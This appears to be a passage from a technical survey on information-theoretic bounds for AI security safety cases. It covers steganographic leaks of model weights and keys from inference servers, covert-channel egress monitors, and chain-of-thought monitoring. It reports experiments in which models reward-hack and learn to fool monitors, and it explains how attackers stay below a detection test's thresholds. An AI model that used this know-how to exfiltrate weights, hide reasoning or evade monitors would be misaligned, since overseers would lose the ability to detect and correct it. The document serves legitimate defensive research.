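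Suppose q is 10% and λ is 5. A reply that crosses the threshold multiplies the score by 5.5, and any other reply halves it. On an honest server the average factor is at most 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not tend to grow. If an attacker makes replies cross the threshold more often, the score can grow rapidly. The alarm sounds when the average of the seven scores reaches 200.

Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a fortune starting at 1 has at most a 0.5% chance of ever reaching 200 if each round multiplies it by no more than 1 on average. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues add another 0.5% for the possibility that one of the limits q is too low, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring continues. This guarantee holds only if the server is clean during calibration and the prompts, model, hardware and software stay the same afterwards. It covers only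 false alarms, and no theorem limits how many attacks the test will miss.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues ran experiments on four open models, using streams of 250 replies resampled 1,000 times from 250 recorded replies. When the attacker did not know the seed, the test detected every attack stream, typically after 6 to 14 replies, and no honest stream set off the alarm. They compared this test with an alarm that goes off at the first token Rinberg and colleagues would class as dangerous. That alarm missed all of these attacks and went off on every honest stream. The false alarms are unsurprising even at a false-positive rate of 0.01% per token, since 250 replies contain roughly 50,000 to 110,000 tokens.

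An attacker who knows the seed can make the departures resemble honest ones. For each model, the table shows three leak rates, in bits per token, and the share of streams that the new test caught within 250 replies.

| Model | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0069: 0% | 0.0182: 45.9% | 0.0357: 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0103: 5.6% | 0.0258: 100% | 0.0474: 100% |
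| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.0096: 0% | 0.0238: 0% | 0.0464: 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0068: 0% | 0.0165: 0% | 0.0304: 0% |

Honest servers running OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B departed from the expected reply more often, even where the right token should have scored well above the alternatives, which made an attacker's changes harder to detect. A safety case therefore cannot apply a detection rate measured on one model to another.

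Monitoring for longer would not always help. An attacker who keeps the frequency of every event below its limit q has at most a 0.5% chance of ever setting off the alarm. With 125 calibration replies, q cannot fall below about 5.6%, even for an event that never occurred among them. More calibration data would lower this minimum. Attacks of one or two replies also escape, because each reply can multiply the score by at most about 9.4, so it takes at least three replies to reach 200.

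### The time to steal a model or a key

The minimum time to steal a model is

T = M / (N × c),

where M is the number of bits the thief needs, N is the number of tokens the thief receives per day, and c is the number of hidden bits per token. Compression reduces M, as Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, demonstrate, so this input is an empirical estimate too.

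One terabyte of text a day is 250 billion tokens, at about four bytes per token. The figures in the table hold if the thief receives all of these tokens and needs the full 8 × 10¹² bits.

| Hidden bits per token | 1-terabyte model | 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (no monitor) | 2 days | 8 tokens |
| 0.08 (0.5% of 16) | 400 days | 1,600 tokens |
| 0.03 | 2.9 years | about 4,300 tokens |
| 0.01 | 8.8 years | 12,800 tokens |

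A thief whose accounts receive only 1% of the replies would need a hundred times as long to steal the model as one who receives them all. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a model stolen over months or years may no longer be worth having. Even the leak of 0.03 bits per token that the sequential test missed on Qwen3-30B-A3B could therefore be tolerable for the weights, as long as the developer enforces the traffic limit and the attacker cannot find prompts that allow a much faster leak.

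The same rate is far too high to protect the key. Replies in the Qwen3-30B-A3B tests averaged about 280 tokens, so 4,300 tokens is about 15 replies. Over 250 replies, the attack that never set off the alarm could have leaked about 2,100 bits, enough for 16 keys.

Catching the attacker may not protect the key either. On Llama-3.2-3B, the test typically caught an attacker without the seed after six replies, and about 130 bits could have leaked by then. These rates are idealised, and the tested attacks work only if the service also shows users how likely the alternative tokens were, which Anthropic's does not. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues expect that attackers could still leak data without this information, but more slowly. They conclude that the leak rate may be low enough to keep a model's weights safe, but not small secrets.

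A server that writes free text for millions of customers outputs far more than the 30-bit limit that protected the signing key, so the developer should keep the key on a different machine.

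## When the leak rate is itself measured by testing

The theorem that limits weight theft counts the replies a monitor would accept, but the leak rate of 0.08 bits per token came from an experiment on ordinary prompts. Many figures in AI security that researchers call information-theoretic also come from tests. A theorem may link these figures to a conclusion, but the tests can miss the worst case.

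### Counting the possible outputs

The 30-bit limit on the signing key came from counting outputs. By the same method, a server that sends one of 8 fixed replies 100 times a day can leak at most 300 bits a day, provided the developer keeps constant everything else an outsider can observe.

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), a study of what an AI agent's web requests can reveal, shows how much must be held fixed. The choice, number, order, timing and size of requests can all carry information. An agent that fetches ten pages in an order it chooses can signal log₂(10!), or about 21.8 bits. If the server above can leave some of its 100 time slots empty, an empty slot counts as a ninth possible reply, and the server's limit rises from 300 to 317 bits a day.

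*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) applies the same count to AI agents, which act by calling software tools. A gate lets a call through only if it uses a capability that the developer has declared, such as reading a file. With D declared capabilities, the gate has D + 1 possible results, including refusal, so each call carries at most log₂(D + 1) bits. For seven capabilities, the limit is 3 bits per call, however the model behaves. But this limit covers only the choice of capability. If calls also contain free text, such as a web address, the count has to include every text the gate would accept.

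*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) uses a similar restriction to protect an agent from untrusted text. A separate model reads the text and may answer only yes or no, so the text can influence the agent's next action by at most 1 bit. The system's secrecy guarantee does not cover timing, the length of network packets or the order of tool calls.

The bits allowed in each reply also add up. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) considered an AI that can only answer questions but may try to manipulate the people who read its answers. One of their designs restricts the AI to a list of answers thought to be safe, but they warned that two such answers could be dangerous in combination. If people trust messages of at most 5 bits, two systems that each supply half of a 10-bit answer can together choose among 1,024 messages instead of 32.

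Counting works best for narrow outputs. A 500-token free-text reply can carry up to about 8,000 bits, enough for 62 signing keys. A developer who needs a lower figure will be tempted to measure it by testing.

### Measuring what known encoders get through

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a program that examines everything an AI agent sends out and rewrites, delays or blocks messages to destroy any data hidden in them. Metere assumes the attacker already controls what the agent tries to send and knows how the monitor works.

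Metere tested the monitor with fifteen encoders, programs that hide data in text, images, sound or the pattern of messages. Each test had four steps:

1. The encoder hid random secret bits in otherwise ordinary output.
2. The monitor processed the output.
3. A matching decoder tried to recover the bits from whatever was left.
4. After many trials, Metere calculated the mutual information between the hidden bits and the recovered ones.

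The result, called the "residual capacity", is 1 bit per hidden bit if the decoder recovers everything and zero if it does no better than guessing. Small samples inflate the estimate of mutual information, so Metere subtracts a standard correction and counts any negative value as zero.

With every protection switched on, fourteen of the fifteen encoders had a residual capacity of zero. The main text results come from 20 trials for each encoder and setting. In the default setting, which is less likely to damage honest messages, four text encoders still got all their data through, although the monitor flagged every attempt. The fifteenth encoder, which hides data in images, still worked under full protection, because stopping it completely would have made the images useless. Metere therefore bounded its capacity by counting the values it could still send. The monitor leaves it 8 possible values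 per image, so it can send at most 3 bits per image.

A test can measure zero leakage even when there is a small leak. If a decoder gets 51% of the hidden bits right, the leak is about 0.0003 bits of information per hidden bit. A test with 1,000 hidden bits would measure exactly zero about 59% of the time.

The choice of encoders is a bigger problem, because a better encoder might send more information. Apart from sampling error, the best of the fifteen encoders therefore gives only a lower limit on the true capacity, just as a privacy audit does for ε, but a safety case needs an upper limit.

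Metere's experiments show that a measured leak rate can be far below the true capacity. One setting of the image filter reduced a standard encoder to chance accuracy, but a slightly altered version still recovered every bit. The default filter stops both versions, but Metere acknowledges that a further variant would get through it intact. Metere left that variant out of scope because blocking it would have changed the images more. The measured leak rates of zero for images therefore apply only to the encoders tested, and the true capacity of the filtered images is known to be higher.

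Metere does not claim to prove that nothing leaks, since an agent can always convey one bit by sending a message or staying silent. Instead, Metere aims for a measurement that others can challenge by adding encoders. Some of the zero results also have stronger support than 20 trials. If the monitor always sorts the fields of a message into the same order, the attacker's choice of order doesn't affect the output, so it carries no information. A developer could cite that argument in a safety case. The 3 bits per image are also a real upper limit, but only for one way of hiding data.

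A proof can also depend on measured quantities through its assumptions. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) offers "certified bounds" on secret signals between AI agents. A small program admits a message only if it follows fixed rules on format, content and random choices. The theorem states that the total leak is at most the leak through the permitted content plus budgets for what the rules do not fully control, such as timing and tool calls. It assumes that these budgets are large enough. In the strictest tests, decoders looking for secret signals did no better than guessing, and an estimate related to mutual information came to 0.0636. Neither result proves that the budgets are large enough, and Tailor treats the decoders' failure as evidence rather than proof.

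### From leaked bits to a number of queries

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tried to calculate how many queries an attacker needs. If each reply reveals at most I bits about what the attacker wants to know, and the attacker accepts a failure probability of ε, their main theorem gives a minimum of

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I.

For a leak of 0.1 bits per query and a 1% failure rate, this is 67 queries.

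They compared the formula with attacks on seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. The attacks had three goals:

- extracting the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model
- jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards
- recovering text that researchers had tried to make a model forget.

In attacks that adapted each query to earlier replies, the number of queries needed was almost exactly inversely proportional to the estimated leak. These attacks took about a thousand queries when only the answer was visible, about a hundred when the service also revealed token probabilities, and a few dozen when it revealed the model's full reasoning. Attacks that did not adapt took far more queries and did not follow this relationship.

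These results can help a developer decide what a service should display, but they do not guarantee a minimum number of queries, partly because the leak may be underestimated. Kaneko and Baldwin used three methods that each estimate a lower limit on mutual information, and took the highest result. The leak is in the formula's denominator, so underestimating it makes the attack look harder than it is, although they call their approach conservative. If the true leak is 0.5 bits instead of 0.1, the formula's minimum falls from 67 queries to 14.

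The leak in the formula must also be the largest that any prompt can cause, whereas the experiments measured the leak for particular attacks. The largest leak from a first prompt can be too low a bound for later prompts, because attackers learn from the model's earlier answers. Suppose a model reveals a confidential document to anyone who quotes its ten-digit reference number. An attacker who guesses the number learns almost nothing on average, but one who has already extracted it gets the whole document in one query. A guarantee therefore has to use the largest leak that any prompt can cause, given anything the attacker might already know.

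The formula is wrong for yes-or-no facts. A reply that states the fact outright reveals 1 bit, so one query is enough, but the formula gives a minimum of seven for a 1% failure rate. If yes and no are equally likely, the correct minimum is (1 − h(ε))/I, where h is the binary entropy function from the key-rate formula for quantum key distribution. At the same failure rate and a leak of 0.1 bits per query, that is 10 queries instead of 67.

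Kaneko and Baldwin also give a version for a secret with K equally likely values:

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I.

This version is sound if I is the largest possible leak per reply. For a 128-bit key and 3 bits per reply, an attacker needs at least 42 replies for a 99% chance of success. But I must be information about the secret here, whereas the experiments estimated information about whether the attack had succeeded, which cannot exceed 1 bit. The formula also fails for small chances of success. For this key, the minimum number of replies it gives is negative when the success rate is below 1 in 128, so it cannot support an objective of one in a billion.

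Later work has presented measured leak rates as if they were upper bounds. *Spore* (2026), a paper on extracting private data from AI agents, uses the same relation with a "reference upper bound" of 1.5 bits per query, which it bases on empirical observations. A reply of a few words can carry much more than 1.5 bits.

### What samples can say about an upper limit

Better estimates would not remove the problem. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered any method that takes N samples and reports a lower limit on mutual information. They required the limit to be correct at least 99% of the time, whatever distribution the samples come from. For 50 or more samples, they proved that the method will, with at least 96% probability, report no more than

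2 ln N + 5 nats.

With 10,000 samples, the largest leak this method can certify is about 34 bits. Certifying a 128-bit leak would take more than 10¹⁸ samples, even if every reply contained the entire key.

A tester can learn little about the number of possibilities from a sample without repeats. Suppose a tester records 10,000 keys and all are different. The generator might choose among 2¹²⁸ keys or only 7 billion, because 10,000 draws would usually contain no repeats in either case. If there are only 7 billion, the replies can leak at most about 33 bits, and a method that must be right for every distribution has to allow for that. A tester who knows that the key came from a sound random generator can certify more, but only by adding that assumption.

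The result contradicts a claim about MINE, one of the three methods Kaneko and Baldwin used. Its inventors argued that a manageable number of samples guarantees an accurate estimate, but McAllester and Stratos found a mistake in the proof. They suggest another estimator that gave realistic values for large mutual information in experiments, but it guarantees neither a lower nor an upper bound.

Their theorem restricts claims that a leak is large, but a safety case has to show that a leak is small, and rare events make that hard. A sample of 10,000 replies, like the 10,000 clean tests, can easily miss an event that happens once in 10,000 replies. If that one reply can carry a megabyte of a model's weights, the average leak is about 800 bits per reply, even though the sample looks clean. If every reply must have one of 8 forms, such a reply adds at most about 0.0003 bits to the average. Without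 some cap on what a reply can carry, no number of samples gives an upper limit on the average leak.

*One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988) describes this asymmetry in statistics. It obtains a lower limit on an unknown quantity by taking the smallest value the quantity has in any distribution reasonably compatible with the sample. The largest value may be infinite, because a compatible distribution can include a rare event that the sample missed.

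Samples can give an upper limit on the leak rate when the tester knows every possible secret and output. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (Stefani, Huber and colleagues, 2013) derives limits for this case that hold for any distribution and any number of independent samples. In its example, a channel transmits one bit and gets it wrong 10% of the time, so the mutual information is 0.531 bits. From 100,000 samples, the paper's simplest method gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.38 to 0.69 bits. A sharper method narrows the interval to between 0.516 and 0.551 bits.

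Estimating the leak rate from samples works for a one-bit secret but not for a signing key. The simplest method needs a number of samples roughly proportional to the number of combinations of secret and output. A 128-bit key and 8 possible replies have 2¹³¹ combinations, far more than anyone could sample. Counting the possible replies gives a limit of 3 bits without any sampling.

Even a narrow interval applies only to the behaviour that produced the samples. A compromised server can use one encoding during the test and another afterwards, and the interval for the first does not bound the leak from the second. The 3-bit limit from counting 8 possible replies holds for both, provided that the list of what an outsider can observe is complete. Testing is a good way to look for gaps in that list. If a decoder reliably recovers 4 bits from a reply that should carry at most 3, the developer has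 overlooked a channel.

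## Monitoring a model's written reasoning: what a monitor can recover

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or a second AI model reads this text and raises an alarm at signs of cheating or sabotage, ideally before the first model acts. Because the monitor relies on the text, a proven upper bound on what the text can reveal also limits what the monitor can detect, so it counts against the safety claim.

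### A safety case in two parts

Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, starts from the arguments that developers can already use. They can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, or that it would reliably choose not to. Most have relied on inability, which becomes harder to show as models improve. Schulz proposes a safety case that makes two claims about a given danger, such as a model copying its own weights out of a server:

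1. The model cannot do it without written reasoning.
2. If the model uses written reasoning to do it, the monitor will notice.

The first claim is plausible because current language models perform a fixed number of sequential steps for each token they write. For a longer calculation, a model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Schulz cites 2025 work by Scott Emmons and colleagues, who found that models reported their steps faithfully when a task required written reasoning. When a model can do the task without written reasoning, the text may be a justification made up afterwards.

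The safety case can tolerate irrelevant or missing steps in the written reasoning, as long as the model cannot work out anything dangerous without the monitor seeing it. But some harmful acts require no reasoning. For example, a model that has read the 128-bit signing key can leak it by copying it into a reply, so the developer would need a separate argument for the key, such as the 30-bit limit.

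Switching off the reasoning is not enough to test the first claim, because the test can misjudge what the model can do without a chain of thought. The model may look more capable than it is if it reasons inside its answer instead. It may also look less capable than it is. Some models do better when they can write meaningless filler tokens, which give them room for extra computation, so a test without those tokens can underestimate them. A model might also underperform on purpose.

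How much a model needs written reasoning also depends on the task. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. The model solved 68.4% of beginners' programming tasks without written reasoning and 69.4% with it. With written reasoning, the share of hard mathematics problems it solved in at least one of four attempts rose from 16% to 34%.

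### The smallest change a detector can notice

The second claim depends on the monitor. Even a perfect monitor's hit rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between normal and abnormal text, as *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) notes for AI agents. More messages increase that distance, and relative entropy limits how fast. If a message x has probability p(x) from a normal model and q(x) from an abnormal one, the relative entropy in nats is

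D = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)).

It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For n independent messages it adds up to nD. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the relative entropy, so for n messages

distance ≤ √(nD/2).

Suppose a certain phrase appears in 10% of a normal model's messages and 11.4% of an abnormal model's, and nothing else differs. D is then about 0.001 nats.

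| Messages | Limit on the distance | Lowest possible sum of the two error rates | Highest hit rate with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.022 | 0.978 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.224 | 0.776 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 0.707 | 0.293 | 76% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The limit is somewhat higher than the true distance, which for this phrase is about 0.18 after 100 messages and 0.53 after 1,000. At 2,000 messages, the limit no longer constrains the distance.

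The same formula gives a detection floor, the smallest departure from normal behaviour that any monitor, however capable, can reliably detect with a given amount of data. If a developer wants the two error rates to sum to at most 10%, the distance must be at least 0.9. This requires D to be at least 0.0016 nats with 1,000 messages, or 0.016 nats with 100. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) cites a related rule of thumb, that reliable detection takes on the order of 1/δ² independent samples, where δ is the distance for one sample. For the phrase, δ is 0.014 and 1/δ² is about 5,100.

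These figures assume a model that misbehaves in every message or in none. If it misbehaves in only one message in ten, the phrase appears in 10.14% of its messages and D falls by a factor of about 100, so the monitor needs about 100 times as many messages. A single catastrophic act gives the monitor very few messages, so the act has to stand out in the text to be detected.

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, applied relative entropy to steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking ones. If a monitor never raises a false alarm, its chance of missing n independent abnormal messages is at least e^(−nD), where D is the relative entropy between the distributions of normal and abnormal messages. For D = 0.001, this minimum is 90% for 100 messages, 37% for 1,000 and 14% for 2,000, where the other limit is already vacuous. If D is zero, the two distributions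 are the same, and a monitor that reads only the text can do no better than guess.

Cachin warned that such results are only as good as the probabilities they assume. This is a serious problem for chains of thought, because nobody has a reliable description of normal reasoning, and it varies from one AI model to the next. A developer can work out what would follow from D = 0.001 but usually cannot show that D has that value.

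D can be zero even when nobody is hiding anything. *The Agent Knew* (2026) considers two versions of a task that differ in one fact, such as whether the agent has permission to change a file. Until the agent comes across that fact, its text and internal activations have the same distribution in both versions. Every monitor then has an AUROC of 0.5, meaning it ranks a violation above an innocent act only half the time. The paper proposes a check that looks up the fact before the agent acts. More generally, *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) advises evaluators to widen what they observe or add a source of information that the system does not control.

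### How much reading the reasoning can help

A monitor usually sees the user's prompt as well, and the prompt alone may give a good idea of whether the model will misbehave. Anwar and colleagues therefore ask how much accuracy a monitor gains by also reading the chain of thought. Let I be the mutual information, in nats, between the reasoning and the monitored property once the prompt is known. For an ideal monitor,

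gain in accuracy ≤ √(2I).

The proof starts with an ideal monitor, which picks the most likely verdict, so its chance of being right is that verdict's probability. Reading the reasoning changes the verdicts' probabilities, and the gain in accuracy cannot exceed the sum of the sizes of those changes. Pinsker's inequality bounds that sum using relative entropy, whose average over all chains of thought equals I.

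If I is 0.02 nats, reading the reasoning adds at most 20 percentage points. If I is 0.5 nats, the limit is 100 points, which rules nothing out. These limits are twice as high as they need to be because the sum counts every change twice, once where a probability rises and once where another falls. A more careful proof gives a limit of √(I/2).

In an appendix, Anwar and colleagues derive a second limit from Fano's inequality, which relates remaining uncertainty to the chance of error. The table compares the two limits for a yes-or-no property when the prompt leaves both answers equally likely.

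| I in nats | Highest accuracy allowed by √(2I) | Highest accuracy allowed by Fano's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 70% | 60% |
| 0.08 | 90% | 70% |
| 0.37 | 100% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 95% |
| 0.64 | 100% | 99% |

Both limits can prove that a monitor is useless, but not that it is adequate. If I is 0.02 nats, a developer who claims 95% accuracy on such a property must be wrong. If I is 0.64 nats, 99% accuracy is possible, but a monitor that misunderstands the text may still do no better than guessing. Even proving a monitor useless requires an upper limit on I, and samples rarely provide one, which is also a problem for measured leak rates.

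Average accuracy is also the wrong measure for rare catastrophes. Suppose a model sabotages 1 task in 10,000. A monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99.99% of the time, so a flawless monitor would be only 0.01 percentage points more accurate. Reasoning that always revealed the sabotage would carry about 0.001 nats of information, for which the formula allows a gain of 4.5 percentage points. The formula holds here, but a monitor that catches every sabotage and one that catches none both satisfy it.

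A model's written reasoning can be useful to a monitor without making the monitor's verdicts more accurate. Suppose a model sabotages 1% of tasks, and its reasoning looks odd in 10% of all tasks, including half of the sabotaged ones. The monitor is still most accurate if it judges every task innocent, because only 5% of the odd cases are sabotage. Yet a developer who reviewed the odd cases by hand would find half of the sabotage.

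The theory also bears on Schulz's first claim. If a model needs its reasoning to solve a task, the reasoning must carry information about the model's output. Anwar and colleagues split this information into a part about the monitored property and a part about everything else in the output. The first part can be zero even when the total is large. In their example, the chain of thought correctly describes a recursive algorithm, but whether the program crashes depends on a detail the model settles only when it writes the code. Information about the output is therefore necessary but not sufficient for the monitor to gain anything. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) makes the same point against relying only on the model's need for its reasoning.

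### Where a real monitor loses information

A real monitor has limited capacity, so it uses only some of the information in front of it. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) measures the loss using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of violations that a monitor blocks and the share of innocent cases that it approves. The best possible balanced accuracy is one half plus half the total variation distance. If the distance is 0.2, the ceiling is 60%, and a monitor that reaches 54% has an oversight gap of 6 points. A better monitor could close that gap, but no monitor reading the same text could exceed 60%.

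Anwar and colleagues trace the loss to two sources:

- The information gap arises when the monitor misjudges what the model will do after writing a given chain of thought. It is the average relative entropy between the real distribution of outputs and the one the monitor expects.
- The elicitation error arises when the monitor misjudges an output even though it knows what the output will be. It is the average relative entropy between the correct verdicts and the monitor's verdicts.

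If these two quantities sum to at most ε nats, the monitor's accuracy is at most √(2ε) below the ideal. A safety case needs this kind of guarantee because it limits how bad the monitor can be. But guaranteeing a small shortfall requires a very small sum. A sum of 0.02 nats allows a shortfall of 20 percentage points, and guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 1 point requires a sum of at most 0.00005 nats.

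Nobody can observe either quantity directly. The information gap depends on the probability of every possible output after every possible chain of thought, and it is infinite if the monitor assigns zero probability to something the model occasionally does. The elicitation error depends on the correct verdict for every output, and a developer who had those verdicts would have little need for the monitor. The guarantee is again about averages, so a monitor that misses every case of a 1-in-10,000 sabotage is only 0.01 percentage points less accurate than a perfect one.

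Using the model as its own monitor makes the information gap exactly zero, because its expectations about its own behaviour are correct, but the developer must then trust the verdict of the model under suspicion. For current models, Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be a larger problem than the information gap, because many known failures involve monitors that accepted a misleading justification or followed instructions planted in the text.

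An ideal monitor that reads the final output is always at least as accurate as an ideal monitor that reads only the reasoning. A real monitor can be more accurate when it reads only the reasoning, because the reasoning may contain explicit information that is hard to work out from the finished code.

### Experiments in which models learned to cheat

Anwar and colleagues also trained models in settings where cheating paid. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and built three environments:

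- In a programming environment based on a collection called MBPP, the model saw two of the three tests for its code. It could cheat by writing code that passed only those two.
- In BigMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the checker accepted the right answer or any negative number, and the instructions hinted at this.
- In Lean4, the model translated mathematical statements into a formal language. The reward depended only on whether the result compiled, so a trivial statement would do.

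The trained models and the monitor were all 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. The monitor read the prompt and the reasoning and judged whether the trained model was cheating. Some runs rewarded only task performance. Others also rewarded the model when the monitor found no cheating. A third group added a reward for reasoning that made the model's own output easier to predict. This reward was based on comparing the output's probability given its own chain of thought with its average probability given 16 chains of thought for the same prompt.

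The table shows results from the end of training. Its last column, calculated from the cheating rate, gives the accuracy of a monitor that ignores the text and always returns the more common verdict.

| Environment and reward | Cheating rate | Monitor's accuracy | Accuracy of a constant verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, task only | 95.7% | 92.5% | 95.7% |
| MBPP, task and monitor | 72.0% | 28.5% | 72.0% |
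| MBPP, with information reward | 11.9% | 88.9% | 88.1% |
| BigMath, task only | 99.1% | 31.9% | 99.1% |
| BigMath, task and monitor | 96.9% | 6.4% | 96.9% |
| BigMath, with information reward | 1.3% | 94.3% | 98.7% |
| Lean4, task only | 85.1% | 16.0% | 85.1% |
| Lean4, task and monitor | 98.4% | 0.8% | 98.4% |
| Lean4, with information reward | 25.8% | 51.2% | 74.3% |

Models rewarded for satisfying the monitor learned to fool it, as earlier researchers had found. More surprisingly, the monitor also failed in BigMath and Lean4 when nothing rewarded the models for fooling it. The models wrote reasoning that looked honest, then gave answers that exploited the loophole. A developer therefore cannot assume that reasoning stays informative just because training never penalised it.

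The information reward greatly reduced cheating in all three environments. In BigMath, the share of correct answers was 19.0%, compared with 0.6% under the task reward alone and 23.6% when the researchers rewarded only correct answers. The results are weaker evidence about the monitor, whose accuracy beats the constant verdict in only one of the nine rows, by less than a point. A constant verdict can't separate honest answers from dishonest ones, so the monitor may still be useful. But most of the rise in its accuracy in BigMath could be because the model had nearly stopped cheating.

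Readability was also a poor guide to what the monitor could recover. An AI judge rated how easy the reasoning was to follow on a scale from 0 to 4. In Lean4, reasoning from the runs that rewarded the task and the monitor scored 4.0, although the monitor was right less than 1% of the time. The judge also scored how completely the reasoning explained the answer, and this coverage score was 0.97 in those runs and 2.47 with the information reward.

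The experiments also show why the √(2I) limit is hard to use. Anwar and colleagues estimated a lower limit on how much information the reasoning carried about the whole output, but proving a monitor useless would take an upper limit. In BigMath the estimates were as low as −0.16 nats, although mutual information cannot be negative. In the MBPP runs that rewarded only the task, the estimate was 0.002 nats, yet the monitor was right 92.5% of the time.

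Several further tests probed the information reward:

- With Gemma-4-12B, a model from another family, the reward cut cheating in Lean4 to 18.4%, from 83.2% under the task reward alone. The monitor was right 51.4% of the time.
- GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, trained on science questions under prompts that explained how the reward worked. The judge found deliberate gaming in at most 1.1% of cases. Under one of these prompts, though, 55.1% of the chains of thought repeated the answer at least twice, compared with 3.8% under an ordinary prompt.
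- In a test with simple equations, a model earned rewards for giving correct answers while making the monitor expect wrong ones. Without the information reward, a 3-billion-parameter model left out steps, and the monitor rejected nearly all its reasoning although almost 60% of its answers were right. Of five runs with the information reward, one stopped trying to fool the monitor and three partly succeeded. The fifth wrote reasoning that the monitor could not understand and became bad at the task, yet had the highest information estimate of all.

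The last run shows a weakness in the method. The program measures how well the model can predict its own output, so a private code scores as highly as plain English. Measuring predictability with a different model would discourage such codes, but Anwar and colleagues left that for future work.

Other researchers have also made reasoning more informative through training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that, on three benchmarks, further training of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model made it easier to predict from the model's reasoning whether its eventual response would be safe.

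### Comparing the model with a trusted reader

Private codes are the hardest case for a detector that looks for unusual text. The detector needs a sample of normal reasoning for comparison, and it fails completely if D is zero. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) looks instead at what different readers can do with the text.

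To measure the "steganographic gap", a tester has two models answer a set of questions with and without the chain of thought. One is the suspected model, and the other is a trusted model that does not know any secret code. The gap is the suspected model's improvement from the chain of thought minus the trusted model's. A positive gap means the text contains something that the trusted model cannot use. Dividing the gap by the suspected model's improvement gives a normalised gap, which is 0 if both models benefit equally and 1 if only the suspected model benefits.

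Because current models are not good at hiding information, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues tested the measure on codes they had introduced. In one test, models tracked a series of coin flips, and some had been trained to use code words for heads and tails. The chain of thought raised the accuracy of the model with the most code words by 52 percentage points. A trusted reader that knew none of the words gained almost nothing from it, and the normalised gap was 0.92. The gap was 0.29 for a reader that knew half of the words, and close to zero whenever the reader and the writer were the same model.

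Other tests support the measure but also show how much it depends on the tester's choices:

- When the researchers scrambled a growing share of the words in a chain of thought, the gap rose steadily from 0 to 1 for a trusted reader as capable as the writer. With a weaker reader it was sometimes negative, because the weaker model had more to gain from the text.
- Scrambling that left numbers intact produced almost no gap when the task was to answer arithmetic questions. The same scrambling produced a large gap when the task was to spot remarks showing that the model knew it was in a test.
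- Giving the trusted reader more time to think reduced the gap, because it worked out the code words more often.
- One model learned to signal loan decisions through the tone of its summaries. The gap was not positive, since any capable model could read the tone. With the summary, the trusted reader predicted the decision correctly 88% of the time, as did the model itself.

The measure can in principle reveal a hidden message even when D is zero. This does not contradict Cachin's result, because the tester observes how the text changes the model's answers as well as the text itself. The tester must be able to show the same text to both models, observe their responses safely, and see the effect during the test, so the test would miss information that a model uses only much later.

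Reasoning can contain hidden content even when the gap is zero, because the tester may have chosen the wrong questions or the suspected model may have answered as if the reasoning did not help it. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues argue that this second failure is difficult to produce, because a model that ignored its own reasoning would look suspicious, and matching the trusted reader would require estimating that reader's ability. Their argument supports keeping the trusted reader's identity secret, but it gives no numerical limit.

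As of April 2026, the same researchers knew of only one leading AI company, Anthropic, that had publicly reported tests for encoded reasoning. Anthropic's researchers had another model paraphrase the chains of thought, trained one copy of a base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases, and compared the results. This comparison would not detect a code that survives paraphrasing, and clumsy paraphrasing could produce a difference even if there were no code.

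### Testing whether a model can evade the monitor

No theorem shows that a monitor is adequate, so Schulz would support the second claim by trying to defeat the monitor, using a method from Emmons and colleagues. Testers give the model more and more help in hiding its reasoning. They first explain how the monitoring works and suggest strategies. They then add a space where the model can plan unobserved, an automated search for better instructions and, finally, reinforcement learning against the monitor. With enough of this training, the models Emmons and colleagues tested evaded the monitor completely.

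A safety case therefore has to state how much help the model may receive before its success at evading the monitor counts. Schulz argues that if the monitor is to work during wide deployment, the model must fail to evade it under every possible prompt, because the model will eventually come across published descriptions of evasion methods. Testers can try only some of those prompts. Enough reinforcement learning also defeats the monitor, so the developer must show that ordinary training put less pressure on the model than the test did, and nobody has a rigorous way to compare the two.

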